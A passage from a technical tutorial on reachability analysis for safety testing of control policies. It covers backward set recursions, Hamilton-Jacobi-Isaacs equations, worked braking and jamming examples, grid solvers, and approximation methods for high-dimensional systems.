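| Steps | The opponent wins from states farther from zero than | Some policy is safe from states within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.7625 |
| 5 | 0.8375 | 0.78125 |

After five steps, the only undecided states lie between 0.78125 and 0.8375 from zero. The width of that band halves at each step.

Liu and Ozay prove that the inside computation converges exponentially for linear systems with disturbances, which they believe is the first such result. The proof requires that the safe set, the disturbance set and the starting set be convex and compact, and that after some number of steps the enlarged set contain the starting set in its interior. If the sets are polytopes, a linear program can check the last condition.

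Without that condition, the computation can stop before it finds every winnable state. Suppose the next state is 0.5x + u + w, with control within 0.1, disturbance within 0.6 and the same unsafe set. Every state within 2 of zero is winnable, because the 0.5x term brings the state back toward zero. But a computation that starts with the states within 1 of zero never grows, because the control cannot guarantee a return to that set in one step from a state slightly outside it. If the computation starts with the states within 1.1 of zero, it reaches 2 in four steps.

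In a two-dimensional example, Liu and Ozay's computation reached the full robust safe set in 16 steps. The error stayed below 4.61 × 0.8ᵏ, a curve they fitted by hand after computing all the sets. The theorem guarantees that such a curve exists, but finding one in advance remains future work. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) gives an explicit limit on the number of steps, but only for stable linear systems with no free control input. This limit could apply to a machine whose linear policy is already fixed, but not to the game in which the control side can still choose its input.

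Rungger and Tabuada give another way to certify winnable states, which doesn't require a known starting set. They run the recursion from the safe set with a slightly exaggerated disturbance bound and stop when a step shrinks the set by no more than the amount added to the bound. Some control can then keep the system inside the last set under the true disturbance. In the scalar example, raising the bound from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the boundary from 2 to 1.375, 1.0625, 0.906, 0.828 and 0.789. The last move is about 0.039, less than the added 0.05, so the computation stops. From 0.789, full control and the worst true disturbance lead to 0.778, which is inside the set. A larger exaggeration stops the computation sooner but certifies fewer states, and may leave none if it is too large.

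### Linear systems and polytopes

Each step of the recursion has to produce a set that the computer can use in the next step. This works well for linear systems of the form x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Ew(t) + K, where A, B and E are matrices and K is a constant vector. If the constraints are polytopes, the computer can store each set as a list of linear inequalities, one for each flat face.

Bertsekas and Rhodes compute the robust safe set. At each step, they shrink the current set so that no disturbance can push a point out of the original, then expand it by everything the control can correct. They then find the states that the matrix A maps into the result and keep only those that were safe to begin with. In the scalar example, the interval [−2, 2] shrinks to [−1.8, 1.8], expands to [−2.8, 2.8], and halves to [−1.4, 1.4] because the dynamics double the state. If the disturbance is wider than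 the set, the first operation leaves nothing, so the robust safe set can vanish suddenly.

Chou and colleagues start from an unsafe polytope and collect every pair (x, w) of a state x and a disturbance w that leads into it for all allowed controls. They then project these pairs onto the state, keeping each x that appears with at least one w. The projected polytope is the target for the next step.

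Requiring a pair to work for all controls doesn't increase the number of inequalities. The control enters a linear system as a separate term, so for each face of the target there is one control that pushes the next state farthest toward the wrong side of that face. If the inequality holds for that control, it holds for all of them. In the scalar example, 2x + u + w > 2 has to hold for every u between −1 and 1. The hardest case is u = −1, which gives 2x + w > 3.

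Projection is the step that takes the most computation. It is easy in the scalar example, where w must be greater than 3 − 2x and at most 0.2, so a suitable w exists only if 3 − 2x < 0.2, or x > 1.4. In general, the standard way to eliminate a variable is to combine every inequality that limits it from below with every one that limits it from above. Ten of each can produce 100 new inequalities, and eliminating each further variable can multiply the number again. Many of the new inequalities are redundant, but finding and removing them also takes time. Yang and Ozay say projection is the reason their polytope software is limited to four dimensions, and for larger systems they switch to zonotopes, a kind of polytope that requires less computation.

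Unsafe sets with several pieces create another difficulty. Even in the scalar example, the unsafe set has two pieces, one on each side of zero. Chou and colleagues work backward from each piece separately and combine the results. They describe this approach as conservative but sound, meaning that every state it finds is in the disturbance winning set, but it can miss some.

The scalar example with d = 0.6 shows what this method can miss. Every state is lost because the bound is above 0.5. From zero, the opponent sees the sign of the control and pushes in the same direction. In the opponent's worst case, this drives the state through 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 to 3.6. But no single disturbance at zero works against every control, because the control can cancel a disturbance it knows in advance. Working backward from each side separately therefore stops at 0.4 and leaves the states within 0.4 of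 zero undecided. Collecting pairs reverses the quantifiers by making the opponent choose a disturbance before seeing the control, like making the cyclist's opponent block a side first.

Keeping all the pieces avoids some of this loss but takes much more computation. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan found that an unrestricted union of polyhedra was impractical to compute for all but the smallest systems, while a single polyhedron often failed to give a useful answer. They divided the state space into regions, kept one polyhedron in each, and used widening, which enlarges the sets to force the computation to stop. The result contains the whole disturbance winning set, so its complement is safe for building a controller. For a tester, the error is the opposite of that in Chou and colleagues' method, because some states from which the controller could win are counted as wins for the disturbance.

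### The winning disturbance strategy

The recursion also lets the tester choose the disturbances. Yang and Ozay keep all the sets D(0), D(1), D(2), ... as layers. When the state is in layer k, the tester simulates the policy to see which control it picks, then looks for a disturbance that takes the system into layer k − 1. One must exist, because the recursion added the state only after establishing that every control has such a disturbance. Repeating this reaches the unsafe set within k steps. This forward phase takes little computation because the tester needs only one suitable disturbance at each step, whereas the backward phase has to compute whole sets.

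In the scalar example with d = 0.2, a state of 1 is in layer 3, which starts at 0.95. Suppose the policy picks the best control, −1. The next state is 1 + w, so the opponent needs a disturbance above 0.1 to push it past 1.1 and into layer 2. If the opponent chooses 0.2 each time, the state goes to 1.2, then 1.6, then 2.4, which is unsafe.

However, starting in the disturbance winning set doesn't produce a violation by itself. With no disturbance, the same policy holds the state at 1 forever. A single disturbance of −0.2 brings the state down to 0.8, where the policy can keep it safe whatever disturbances follow.

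The opponent also has to choose the disturbance based on the control that the policy actually used. With d = 0.6, a disturbance of 0.6 at every step defeats a policy that applies no control at zero and pushes fully back toward zero from everywhere else. But a policy that applies −0.6 at zero would keep the state there forever under the same disturbances, and the opponent would have to push the other way to defeat it. Testers therefore cannot assume that a disturbance sequence recorded against one policy will defeat another.

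The pairs that Chou and colleagues store partly avoid this problem. Each pair contains a disturbance that works for every control, so the tester can look it up from the state without knowing which control the policy will apply. At a state of 1.45, for example, any disturbance above 0.1 leads to a violation in the next step whatever the control. The tester still has to look up a new disturbance at each step, because the state depends on the controls the policy applied earlier.

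Failures that start in the disturbance winning set, which Yang and Ozay call "generic", don't show a flaw in a particular policy. The strategy becomes useful when a test starts in the robust safe set and the policy makes a mistake, for instance when a weak policy in the scalar system lets the state drift past 0.8. The tester can then use the stored layers to turn the mistake into a violation.

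## Computing the set in continuous time

Cars and drones move continuously, so a discrete-time model is an approximation, and its results depend on the length of the time step. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability models continuous motion directly. It solves a partial differential equation to find the value function, which gives each state's score under optimal play. The disturbance winning set is the set of states whose value is below a threshold. The method handles nonlinear dynamics and sets of any shape, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

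### The differential game

In continuous time, the dynamics give the state's rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u, w), instead of its next value. The game runs from a time t to a final time T. The performance metric m(x) is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. As before, a trajectory's score is the lowest value of m(x) along it. The control is chosen to raise this score and the disturbance to lower it.

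The original question was only who wins, which game theorists call a "game of kind". A game with a numerical score is a "game of degree". *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes converting the first into the second as the essence of the method, because a score can be found by solving an equation, and the score's sign still shows who wins.

The disturbance plays a strategy, a rule that maps a whole control signal to a whole disturbance signal. Without a restriction, such a rule could respond now to braking that happens three seconds later. The game therefore allows only **non-anticipative strategies**, which can react to past and present control but not to future control. Formally, if two control signals are identical up to some moment, the disturbance's responses to them must also be identical up to that moment.

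The tutorial explains that the disturbance strategy can model wind even though wind doesn't react to a drone's motors. The strategy represents the gust pattern, among all those the bound allows, that is worst for the chosen control signal.

The value function is the score under optimal play:

*V(x, t) = inf over strategies γ, sup over control signals u, of the lowest m(x(s)) for s between t and T*

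The infimum and supremum are the limits each side can approach, even if no single strategy or signal reaches them. Choosing its strategy first doesn't put the disturbance at a disadvantage, because the strategy specifies a response to every control signal.

### From the game to an equation

The derivation splits the game a short time δ after its start. The lowest metric over the whole game is either the lowest during those first δ seconds or the lowest afterwards, whichever is smaller. Under optimal play, the lowest value afterwards is V at the state the system has reached by then. This gives the dynamic programming principle:

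*V(x, t) = inf sup of min{ lowest m during the first δ seconds, V(x(t + δ), t + δ) }*

Hirsch and colleagues prove a general version, in which the value function at any intermediate time can replace the rest of the game.

Over a very short time, the state moves by about δ times f. Let ∇V be the gradient of V, the list of rates at which V changes with each state variable. The later value is then about V + δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V · f), and the lowest metric during the first δ seconds is about m(x). Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides leaves zero on the left and the smaller of two expressions on the right. The factor δ doesn't affect whether the smaller one is zero, so it can be dropped. As δ shrinks to zero, the result is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

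*min{ m(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0*

At the final time no game is left, so V(x, T) = m(x).

The first expression, m − V, is the difference between the metric now and the worst it will reach. It can't be negative, because the trajectory includes the present. The second expression is the rate at which the value changes along the trajectory when both sides choose their best inputs. Its max-min part is called the Hamiltonian. The maximum over u comes first because the disturbance can respond to the current control.

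At least one of the two expressions has to be zero, and neither can be negative. If m has yet to reach its lowest value, m is greater than V, so the second expression is zero and the value stays constant under optimal play. If m is at its lowest value now, m equals V, and the control can keep the value from falling further.

The equation uses the gradient of V, but V can have kinks where no gradient exists, for instance where passing an obstacle on the left or the right is equally good. A *viscosity solution* handles a kink by using the gradients of smooth functions that touch V there. The left side of the equation must be at least zero for functions that touch from above and at most zero for those that touch from below. Hirsch and colleagues prove that V is continuous and is the only continuous viscosity solution with the correct final values.

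### A braking example

Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead. The gap is h metres and the closing speed is v m/s, so dh/dt = −v. The policy can brake at a rate u between 0 and 6 m/s², and the disturbance w, such as the car ahead slowing down, can be anywhere from −2 to 2 m/s², so dv/dt = −u + w. The metric is the gap, and a violation occurs when h falls below 0.

With full braking and the worst disturbance, the closing speed falls at 4 m/s². It reaches zero after v/4 seconds, and by then the gap has shrunk by v²/8 metres. For v at or above 0 and a long enough game, the value is therefore:

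*V = h − v²/8*

If v is negative, the gap is already growing, and V is simply h.

This value doesn't depend on time, so ∂V/∂t is zero. The first expression in the equation is m − V = v²/8, which is never negative. The gradient is 1 with respect to h and −v/4 with respect to v, so the second expression is:

*max over u of min over w of [ −v + (v/4)(u − w) ]*

The maximum is at u = 6 and the minimum at w = 2, which gives −v + v = 0. The smaller of v²/8 and 0 is 0, as the equation requires. For negative v, the first expression is 0 and the second is −v, which is positive, so the equation holds there too.

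At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the boundary of the disturbance winning set is at a gap of 400/8 = 50 metres. With no disturbance, the full 6 m/s² of braking is available and the boundary is at 400/12 = 33.3 metres. If a test starts at 40 metres, full braking without a disturbance brings the closing speed to zero with 6.7 metres to spare, but the disturbance can force a crash whatever policy is used. Raising the disturbance limit from 2 to 3 m/s² moves the boundary from 50 to 66.7 metres.

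A short test has a smaller winning set because it may end before the disturbance can win. With τ seconds left and τ less than v/4, the value is h − vτ + 2τ². Its time derivative ∂V/∂t is v − 4τ and the Hamiltonian is −v + 4τ, so they sum to zero. At 20 m/s with two seconds left, the boundary of the winning set is at 32 metres. With five or more seconds left, it is at 50 metres.

A function can pass the check without time and still be wrong. In a comparison of methods, *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists the infinite-horizon equation as having no unique solution. The braking example has many solutions. One is the smaller of V and −10 at every state. Wherever V is above −10, this function is constant, so its gradient and the second expression are both zero and the equation still holds. But the function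 is negative everywhere, so a tester who used it would conclude that the disturbance wins from every state. Starting from the correct final values and working backward in time excludes such solutions, and discounted versions of the equation also have a unique solution.

The term m − V is also necessary. Without it, the equation gives only the gap at the final time. A car that starts 40 metres away at 20 m/s and brakes fully against the worst disturbance has a gap of −10 metres after five seconds, but the equations of motion let it pass through the car ahead and reverse, so the gap is 40 metres again after ten. A ten-second computation without the term would therefore miss the collision.

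Mitchell's 2007 lecture prevents this by giving the disturbance an additional input that can halt the motion, which it uses to keep the car in place once it has crashed. The resulting equation is ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, where H is the Hamiltonian. The algorithm in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) is based on a proof that the reachable set is the zero sublevel set of this equation's viscosity solution, the set of states where the solution is at most zero.

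### Thresholds and worst-case inputs

One value function covers every threshold of its metric, so the braking formula also gives the winning sets for larger required gaps. At 20 m/s, the car needs more than 50 metres to be sure of avoiding a crash, 54 metres to keep a gap of 4 metres, and 60 metres to keep a gap of 10 metres. Fisac and colleagues prove that, in an infinite-horizon game, the states whose value is at or above any given non-negative level form a robust controlled invariant set, because the control can always keep the value from falling.

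A different metric needs a new computation. If the gap must always be at least the distance the cars close in one second, the metric is h − v. Under worst-case braking from 20 m/s, this metric is lowest when the closing speed falls to 4 m/s, and the boundary is at an initial gap of 52 metres. No single threshold on the gap gives this set at every speed.

Testers also can't combine the value functions of separate requirements to get the value function of a combined one. In a counterexample from Hirsch and colleagues, a point starts at −2 and moves for four seconds at a speed of u + w, with u between 0 and 1 and w between −1 and 1. It succeeds if it either enters the strip between −1 and 1 or finishes below 1. A constant disturbance of −1 keeps it out of the strip, and a constant disturbance of 1 makes it finish above 1, so the disturbance can prevent either goal on its own. It can't prevent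 both, because the point has to cross the strip to get above 1. A tester who computed the disturbance winning set for each goal and intersected the two would conclude that the disturbance can force failure from this state, although every policy succeeds from it.

The gradient of V determines the best control and the worst disturbance, which are the inputs that attain the maximum and the minimum in the Hamiltonian. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gradient with respect to v is −5, so each additional 1 m/s reduces the worst-case gap by 5 metres. The best control therefore reduces v as fast as possible, and the worst disturbance increases it. In the tutorial's example of a constant-speed car that can only steer, the best steering is always as far as possible to one side, and the sign of the gradient with respect to heading determines which side.

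This also measures a policy's mistakes. Suppose a policy starts 60 metres away at 20 m/s but brakes at only 4 m/s². The value starts at 10 metres, and under the worst disturbance it initially changes at −20 + 5 × (4 − 2) = −10 metres per second. It reaches zero after about 1.06 seconds, and from then on the disturbance can force a crash even if the policy switches to full braking. The crash happens several seconds later, so a tester who looked only at the last moments before the crash would miss the mistake.

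### When the order of moves matters

In the braking example, it makes no difference whether the control or the disturbance responds to the other. **Isaacs's condition** states when this is true. For every state x and every vector p that could be a gradient:

*max over u of min over w of p · f(x, u, w) = min over w of max over u of p · f(x, u, w)*

The condition always holds when the control and the disturbance enter the dynamics as separate terms, because each side can then choose its best input without considering the other's. It can fail when the effect of one input depends on the other.

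Suppose a drone streams data over a radio link while a jammer tries to block it. The radio's frequency u and the jammer's frequency w both lie between −1 and 1, and the amount of buffered data changes at a rate of (u − w)² − 0.5. The buffer must not run empty. If the jammer can respond instantly, it matches the radio's frequency and the buffer drains at 0.5 per second, so it eventually runs empty from any starting level. If the radio can respond instantly, it moves to the end of the band farther from the jammer, which is always at least 1 away, and the buffer never drains.

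In *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2018) define a separate robust safe set for each order of moves and note that the two sets are the same under Isaacs's condition. If the condition fails, the set for a disturbance that responds to the control can be smaller. The winner from a state in only one of the sets then depends on what the tester decides each side can observe.

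The usual computation gives the disturbance an advantage. CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as small, making the unsafe set only slightly more conservative. That may be true for many vehicles, but in the radio example the advantage determines who wins from every state.

Randomness can settle such games. If the radio switches at random between −1 and 1, and the jammer must choose its frequency before detecting the switch, (u − w)² averages at least 1 and the buffer fills. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, prove that games without Isaacs's condition have a well-defined value if both players may randomise independently over ever shorter time intervals. *Value in mixed strategies for zero-sum stochastic differential games without Isaacs condition* (2014) extends this to systems with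 random noise. If the condition doesn't hold, a tester should therefore be careful about calling a failure unavoidable, since a randomised policy might have prevented it against any disturbance that can't react instantly.

### A reply to each strategy or one usable policy

A state belongs to the robust safe set if, for every disturbance strategy, some control signal avoids a violation. That signal can be different for each strategy, but a real policy doesn't know which strategy it faces and has to choose its input from the current state. So it isn't obvious that an engineer could build a policy that avoids failure from every state in the set.

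For a test of fixed length, a single control policy works against every disturbance if the value V is strictly above the threshold. Suppose the control chooses an input every δ seconds and holds it, while the disturbance can observe that input and vary freely until the next choice. This is a discrete-time game like the one in the backward recursion, and its best control depends only on the current state and the time. As δ shrinks, the game's value approaches V, so for small enough δ it is also above the threshold, and the game's best control is a policy that works against every disturbance.

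For example, suppose a point moves sideways at a speed of u + w, where the control u and the disturbance w are both between −1 and 1, and must stay less than 0.1 from the centre line. A policy that corrects its course every 0.05 seconds can keep the point within 0.05 of the line, whatever the disturbance. But if the point must stay exactly on the line, no correction interval is short enough.

That second case lies on the boundary of what the control can achieve. Choi and colleagues point out that on the boundary of a closed set, the disturbance can respond to the current control and push the state out of the set. They therefore call a set robustly invariant if, for every distance ε and every time T, the control can keep the state within ε of the set until T. This allowance is unnecessary for an open set.

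The simplest candidate policy, which Fisac and colleagues use, applies the best control from the gradient. In the braking example, this policy brakes fully whenever the gap is closing, and it succeeds from every state with a positive value. However, there is no gradient to follow at a kink. Choi and colleagues found a related problem with forward reachable tubes. These can fail to be invariant if their boundary isn't smooth, because the necessary condition then holds only almost everywhere on the boundary. To show that a failure was avoidable, a tester can run the gradient policy from the same starting state and check that it succeeds.

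### The 2026 correction

Level set theorems show how to obtain winning sets from a value function. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, July 2026) corrects errors in how several of these theorems treat states whose value is exactly at the threshold.

In the corrected theorem, the control wins from every state with V > 0 and the disturbance wins from every state with V ≤ 0. The inequality is always strict for the control and non-strict for the disturbance, because the disturbance can respond instantly. The theorem has two conditions that earlier versions often omitted.

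The first condition is that, for each state and control input, the velocities the disturbance can produce form a convex set, meaning any velocity between two possible ones is also possible. This always holds if the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and the set of allowed disturbances is convex. The 2005 theorem by Mitchell and colleagues lacked this condition.

Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues show why it matters with the example of a point drifting toward an obstacle that is a single spot directly ahead. The point moves sideways at a speed of u + w, where the control u can be anything between −1 and 1 but the disturbance w must be exactly −1 or 1. By switching rapidly between −1 and 1, the disturbance can bring the point arbitrarily close to the obstacle, so the value is zero and, under the old theorem, the disturbance wins.

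In fact, the control can make the point miss the obstacle. It keeps u = 0 until the point is slightly off course, which must happen because the disturbance can't be zero. It then steers away at full speed, and the disturbance can at best cancel this, so the point misses. If w could take any value between −1 and 1, the disturbance could set w = −u and make the point hit the obstacle exactly.

The second condition is that the set of failing trajectories is closed, meaning that if a sequence of failing trajectories converges, its limit also fails. This holds if obstacles include their boundaries and goals exclude theirs. A 2015 theorem by Fisac, Chen, Tomlin and Sastry allowed goals that include their boundaries.

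In the second counterexample, w can take any value between −1 and 1, and the control tries to reach the spot instead of avoiding it. The value is again zero, so the control should win under the 2015 theorem. But the disturbance can observe which way the control steers in the first instant and push the same way at full strength from then on. The control can cancel that push but can't undo the tiny initial drift, so the point always misses the spot.

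In the braking example, a violation occurs when the gap falls below zero, so the unsafe set doesn't include its boundary. From 50 metres at 20 m/s, full braking against the worst disturbance reduces the gap to exactly zero, which isn't a violation. If touching the other car counts as a crash, as the corrected theorem requires, the disturbance wins from 50 metres. The same applies to other thresholds, so a value above 4 guarantees that some policy can keep the gap above 4 metres, but a value of exactly 4 doesn't.

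Hirsch and colleagues say that these issues shouldn't immediately concern practitioners. That seems right for testing, because the affected states usually form a thin surface and numerical errors near it are much larger. It is still safer to treat a failure as avoidable only if the value at its starting state is clearly above the threshold.

### Solving the equation on a grid

Few systems have a closed-form value function like h − v²/8, so testers usually compute it numerically. The solver divides the state space into a grid and stores one value at each point. It starts at the final time, when the value equals the metric, and works backward in short time steps. At each point, it estimates the gradient from neighbouring values, finds the best control and the worst disturbance, and multiplies the resulting Hamiltonian by the time step. It adds this product to the stored value and keeps the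 smaller of the sum and the metric. For an infinite-horizon problem, it continues until the values stop changing.

The tutorial describes two free toolboxes for computing the set, one in MATLAB and a faster one in C++ that can use graphics processors. The user supplies the dynamics, the metric and the grid, and derives by hand the formulas for the best inputs. The grid must be large enough to contain the whole winning set.

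The grid spacing introduces error into the computed set. Suppose the solver stores the braking example at closing speeds 1 m/s apart and estimates the gradient at each speed from the next lower one. Once the values settle, each step up to a speed v lowers the value by v/4 metres. At 20 m/s these steps add up to (1 + 2 + ... + 20)/4 = 52.5 metres, so the computed boundary is 2.5 metres beyond the correct 50 metres. Halving the spacing moves the boundary to 51.25 metres. More accurate gradient estimates reduce the error further.

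In this case, the error makes some winnable states look lost, but on other problems it can make lost states look winnable. A grid solution therefore approximates the winning set without proving that any particular state is inside or outside it. Xue and colleagues note that rigorous convergence results usually require a continuous value function. The fixed-horizon problem has one, but undiscounted infinite-horizon value functions can be discontinuous.

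Memory is the main limit. With 100 points along each axis and 8 bytes for each value, a system with three state variables needs 8 megabytes. With six it needs 8 terabytes, and with ten it needs 800 million terabytes. A coarser grid needs less, but even 20 points per axis would take about 82 terabytes in ten dimensions.

Computing time grows even faster than memory as the grid becomes finer. The standard solvers are stable only if the state moves no more than about one cell per time step, so halving the grid spacing also halves the time step. In three dimensions, that means eight times as many points and twice as many steps, or 16 times the work. Larger systems need methods that avoid a full grid, such as neural networks or, for linear dynamics, the Hopf formula.

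## Approximating the sets when the state has many dimensions

A full grid becomes impractical at around six state variables, so testers of machines with more variables have to use approximate sets. An approximation can still support a definite conclusion from a test if the tester knows whether it makes the disturbance winning set too small or too large.

### The direction of the error

An inner approximation lies inside the true set, and an outer approximation contains it. The disturbance can force a violation from every state in an inner approximation of the disturbance winning set, so a test that starts there is unwinnable. A test that starts in an inner approximation of the robust safe set is winnable. Because the two sets are complements, a test that starts outside an outer approximation of the disturbance winning set is also winnable. States in neither inner approximation remain undecided.

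In the braking example, the disturbance's winning set at a closing speed of 20 m/s contains gaps of up to 50 metres. Suppose one computation certifies that the disturbance wins from any gap under 45 metres, and another certifies that some policy wins from any gap above 60 metres. The tester can then excuse a crash that starts at 40 metres and blame the policy for one that starts at 65. A crash that starts at 55 metres was also avoidable, but the tester can't show this because neither computation covers that gap.

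A tester who treats one of these approximations as the exact set can misjudge a policy. Using 45 metres as the boundary, the tester would blame a policy for a crash from 47 metres, which no policy could be sure of preventing. Using 60 metres, the tester would excuse the crash from 55 metres.

| Computed disturbance winning set | Wrong verdict it can produce | Verdict that still holds |
|---|---|---|
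| Too small (inner approximation) | An unavoidable failure counts as avoidable | "Unwinnable", for states inside the set |
| Too large (outer approximation) | An avoidable failure counts as unavoidable | "Winnable", for states outside the set |
| Too small in some places and too large in others | Either | Neither, without a further check |

Engineers who design controllers mainly need the outer approximation, because a controller that avoids more states than necessary is still safe, if overly cautious. Testers need both, because they can't show that a failure was unavoidable without an inner approximation of the winning set.

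### Splitting the system into subsystems

Two three-dimensional grids with 100 points per axis together hold 2 million values, while one six-dimensional grid holds a trillion. Splitting a system into smaller parts therefore saves memory, but it must be possible to combine the results for the parts into a result for the full system.

Suppose a drone's horizontal and vertical motions have separate controls and separate disturbances, and the obstacle is a box. The drone hits the box only if it is within the box's horizontal and vertical ranges at the same time. For a fixed final time, the tester can compute a winning set for each motion and intersect the two to get the exact winning set for the full system. This works because the disturbance wins if it can force the drone into both ranges at that time, and the control wins if it can keep the drone out of either one.

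Over a time interval, the intersection is too large because it can include starts from which the disturbance can force the drone into the horizontal range only between seconds 1 and 2 and into the vertical range only between seconds 4 and 5, so the drone never hits the box. The intersection is an outer approximation, so it still certifies winnable starts.

Shared inputs can cause the opposite error. Suppose the same control and the same disturbance drive two copies of the earlier scalar system, in which the next state is 2x + u + w, and each state must stay within 2 of zero. Each copy on its own is winnable for the controller from any state within 0.8 of zero. But if one copy starts at 0.7 and the other at −0.7, a single control can't push the first down and the second up. The distance between them doubles at every step whatever the inputs are, so after two steps it has grown from 1.4 to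 5.6, and at least one copy must be more than 2 from zero. Combining the separate results would label this start winnable for the controller. Any state that is lost for one copy alone is also lost for the pair, so the union of the separate disturbance winning sets is an inner approximation of the pair's disturbance winning set.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes an exact decomposition for some nonlinear systems whose parts share states, controls or disturbances. It gives two examples, a six-dimensional acrobatic quadrotor avoiding an obstacle and a ten-dimensional quadrotor near hover reaching a target. Wetzlinger and Althoff classify the obstacle-avoidance work under problems without a disturbance. They add that this work initially gave no rigorous results when the subsystems needed conflicting controls, but that later work addressed this.

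If the parts don't separate exactly, the tester can treat a state that links them as an extra disturbance. For example, a drone's lift depends on its tilt. If the tilt never exceeds 30 degrees, the vertical part of the thrust is 87% to 100% of the total. A tester can analyse height and climb rate alone and let the opponent choose that fraction at every instant. A real drone can't change its tilt instantly, so this opponent is too strong and the computed winning set is too large. If the control side chooses the fraction instead, the control is too strong and the computed set is too small, which makes it an inner approximation. The true set lies between the two results, and the gap between them widens as the range of tilts grows.

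### Propagating sets through linear dynamics

For linear systems, the tester can avoid grids and move whole sets backward in time. Wetzlinger and Althoff prove that three operations give the winning set for a fixed final time: expanding the unsafe set by every displacement the disturbance can cause in the available time, shrinking the result by every displacement the control can cause, and then running the undisturbed motion backward.

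Suppose a point moves along a line with velocity u + w, where the control u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the disturbance w lies between −1 and 1. The unsafe set is the interval [−1, 1]. In two seconds, the disturbance can shift the point by up to 2 and the control can shift it by up to 1. Expanding the unsafe interval by 2 on each side to account for the disturbance gives [−3, 3], and shrinking the result by 1 on each side to account for the control gives [−2, 2]. The disturbance can therefore place the point in the unsafe interval after exactly two seconds from any state within 2 of zero.

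When the state has many dimensions, the shape used to represent the sets determines how much computation these operations take. Wetzlinger and Althoff use **zonotopes** to represent the effects of the inputs. A zonotope is defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. Each of its points is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A cube in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners but only 100 generators. To add two zonotopes, the computer adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. To apply a linear map, it multiplies the centre and every generator by a matrix.

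The unsafe set is a polytope stored as a list of faces, and no known algorithm adds a zonotope to such a polytope exactly in polynomial time. The method instead pushes each face outward as far as the zonotope reaches in that direction. For example, adding the diagonal segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) to the square with the same corners gives a hexagon of area 12. Pushing out the square's four faces gives a larger square of area 16, which includes two corners that the exact sum leaves out. The computed set is therefore an outer approximation. Adding more face directions tightens it, but shortening the time steps alone doesn't remove the error.

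The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of states for this outer approximation and with roughly its 4.5th power for the time-interval set. Wetzlinger and Althoff tested both computations on a platoon of trucks with three states per truck, where the disturbance is the acceleration of the leading truck. With a horizon of two seconds, the fixed-time set took 84 seconds to compute for 2,001 states. The time-interval set, which accounts for collisions at any moment, took 70 seconds for 99 states and exceeded the 100-second limit at 150. In a four-state pursuit game, the new method took 0.11 seconds, while a grid solver with 35 points per axis took 197 seconds and gave similar results.

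For a tester, these timings cover only half the problem, because an outer approximation of the disturbance's winning set certifies only starts from which the controller can win. The paper also gives an inner approximation for a fixed time, though the truck benchmark doesn't include it. If the disturbance can force a violation at a fixed time, it can force one during the interval containing that time, so the inner approximation could certify starts from which the controller can't win.

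The "AE" definition that Wetzlinger and Althoff use applies to complete control trajectories, so the disturbance can depend on control inputs that haven't happened yet. This foresight matters when the disturbance acts slowly, for instance by changing a velocity, because it then has to start cancelling a control input in advance. The resulting set can be larger than the disturbance's winning set in the usual game. Starts outside an outer approximation of this larger set are still guaranteed to be winnable for the policy, but an inner approximation may include some states from which a policy could win against a disturbance without foresight.

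Nonlinear systems need a similar allowance when their dynamics are linearised. One analysis of a six-state drone model added disturbance to cover the linearisation error, and the computation took 2.4 seconds for three combinations of input limits. The extra disturbance makes the opponent stronger than any real one, so the method can certify that the controller can win from a given starting state, but it can't certify that a state is unwinnable.

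When the requirement is to reach a goal, the certificate works in the opposite direction. An inner approximation of the states that can reach the goal certifies that a test is winnable. The same paper computes one for a system with 999 state variables in 45 seconds at a fixed time, and for one with 300 in 22 seconds over a time interval.

### Solving for one state at a time

After a failure, a tester may need the value at only one state, the one where the test started. The **Hopf formula** gives this value directly, without a grid. It applies when the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state and the performance metric is a convex function. With τ seconds left, the value at the final time is:

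*V(x) = max over p of { p · x + τH(p) − c(p) }*

Here p is a vector of possible slopes of the value function, H is the Hamiltonian, and c(p) is the largest value of p · x − m(x) over all states x, where m is the metric. If H changes with time, an integral of H over time replaces τH(p). Linear dynamics usually make H depend on the state, but a change of coordinates that moves with the undisturbed system removes this dependence.

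Suppose a robot stands on a railway crossing that extends 1 metre to each side of its centre, and a train arrives in one second. The robot can drive at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a disturbance can change its speed by up to 1 m/s, so H(p) = |p|. The metric is |x| − 1, so c(p) is 1 for slopes between −1 and 1 and infinite otherwise. If the robot starts 0.5 metres ahead of the centre, the formula maximises 0.5p + |p| − 1. This is 0.5 at p = 1 (leaving forward) and −0.5 at p = −1 (leaving backward). The maximum is 0.5, so the robot can clear the crossing by half a metre.

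The expression has a separate peak at each end. A search that starts from a negative slope climbs to −0.5 and stops, and the tester wrongly concludes that the robot can't avoid being hit by the train. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* suggests starting the search from several points, which makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The value at any single slope can't exceed the maximum, so a search that misses the best slope can only underestimate it. A positive result at any slope therefore proves that the control side can be clear of the unsafe set at the final time. A negative result proves nothing unless the tester knows that the search found the overall maximum. This is a problem for requirements that apply throughout a test, because avoiding the unsafe set at each separate time doesn't guarantee avoiding it over the whole interval. Only an "unwinnable" verdict carries over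 from a fixed time, and proving it requires the overall maximum.

#### Extending the formula to nonlinear systems

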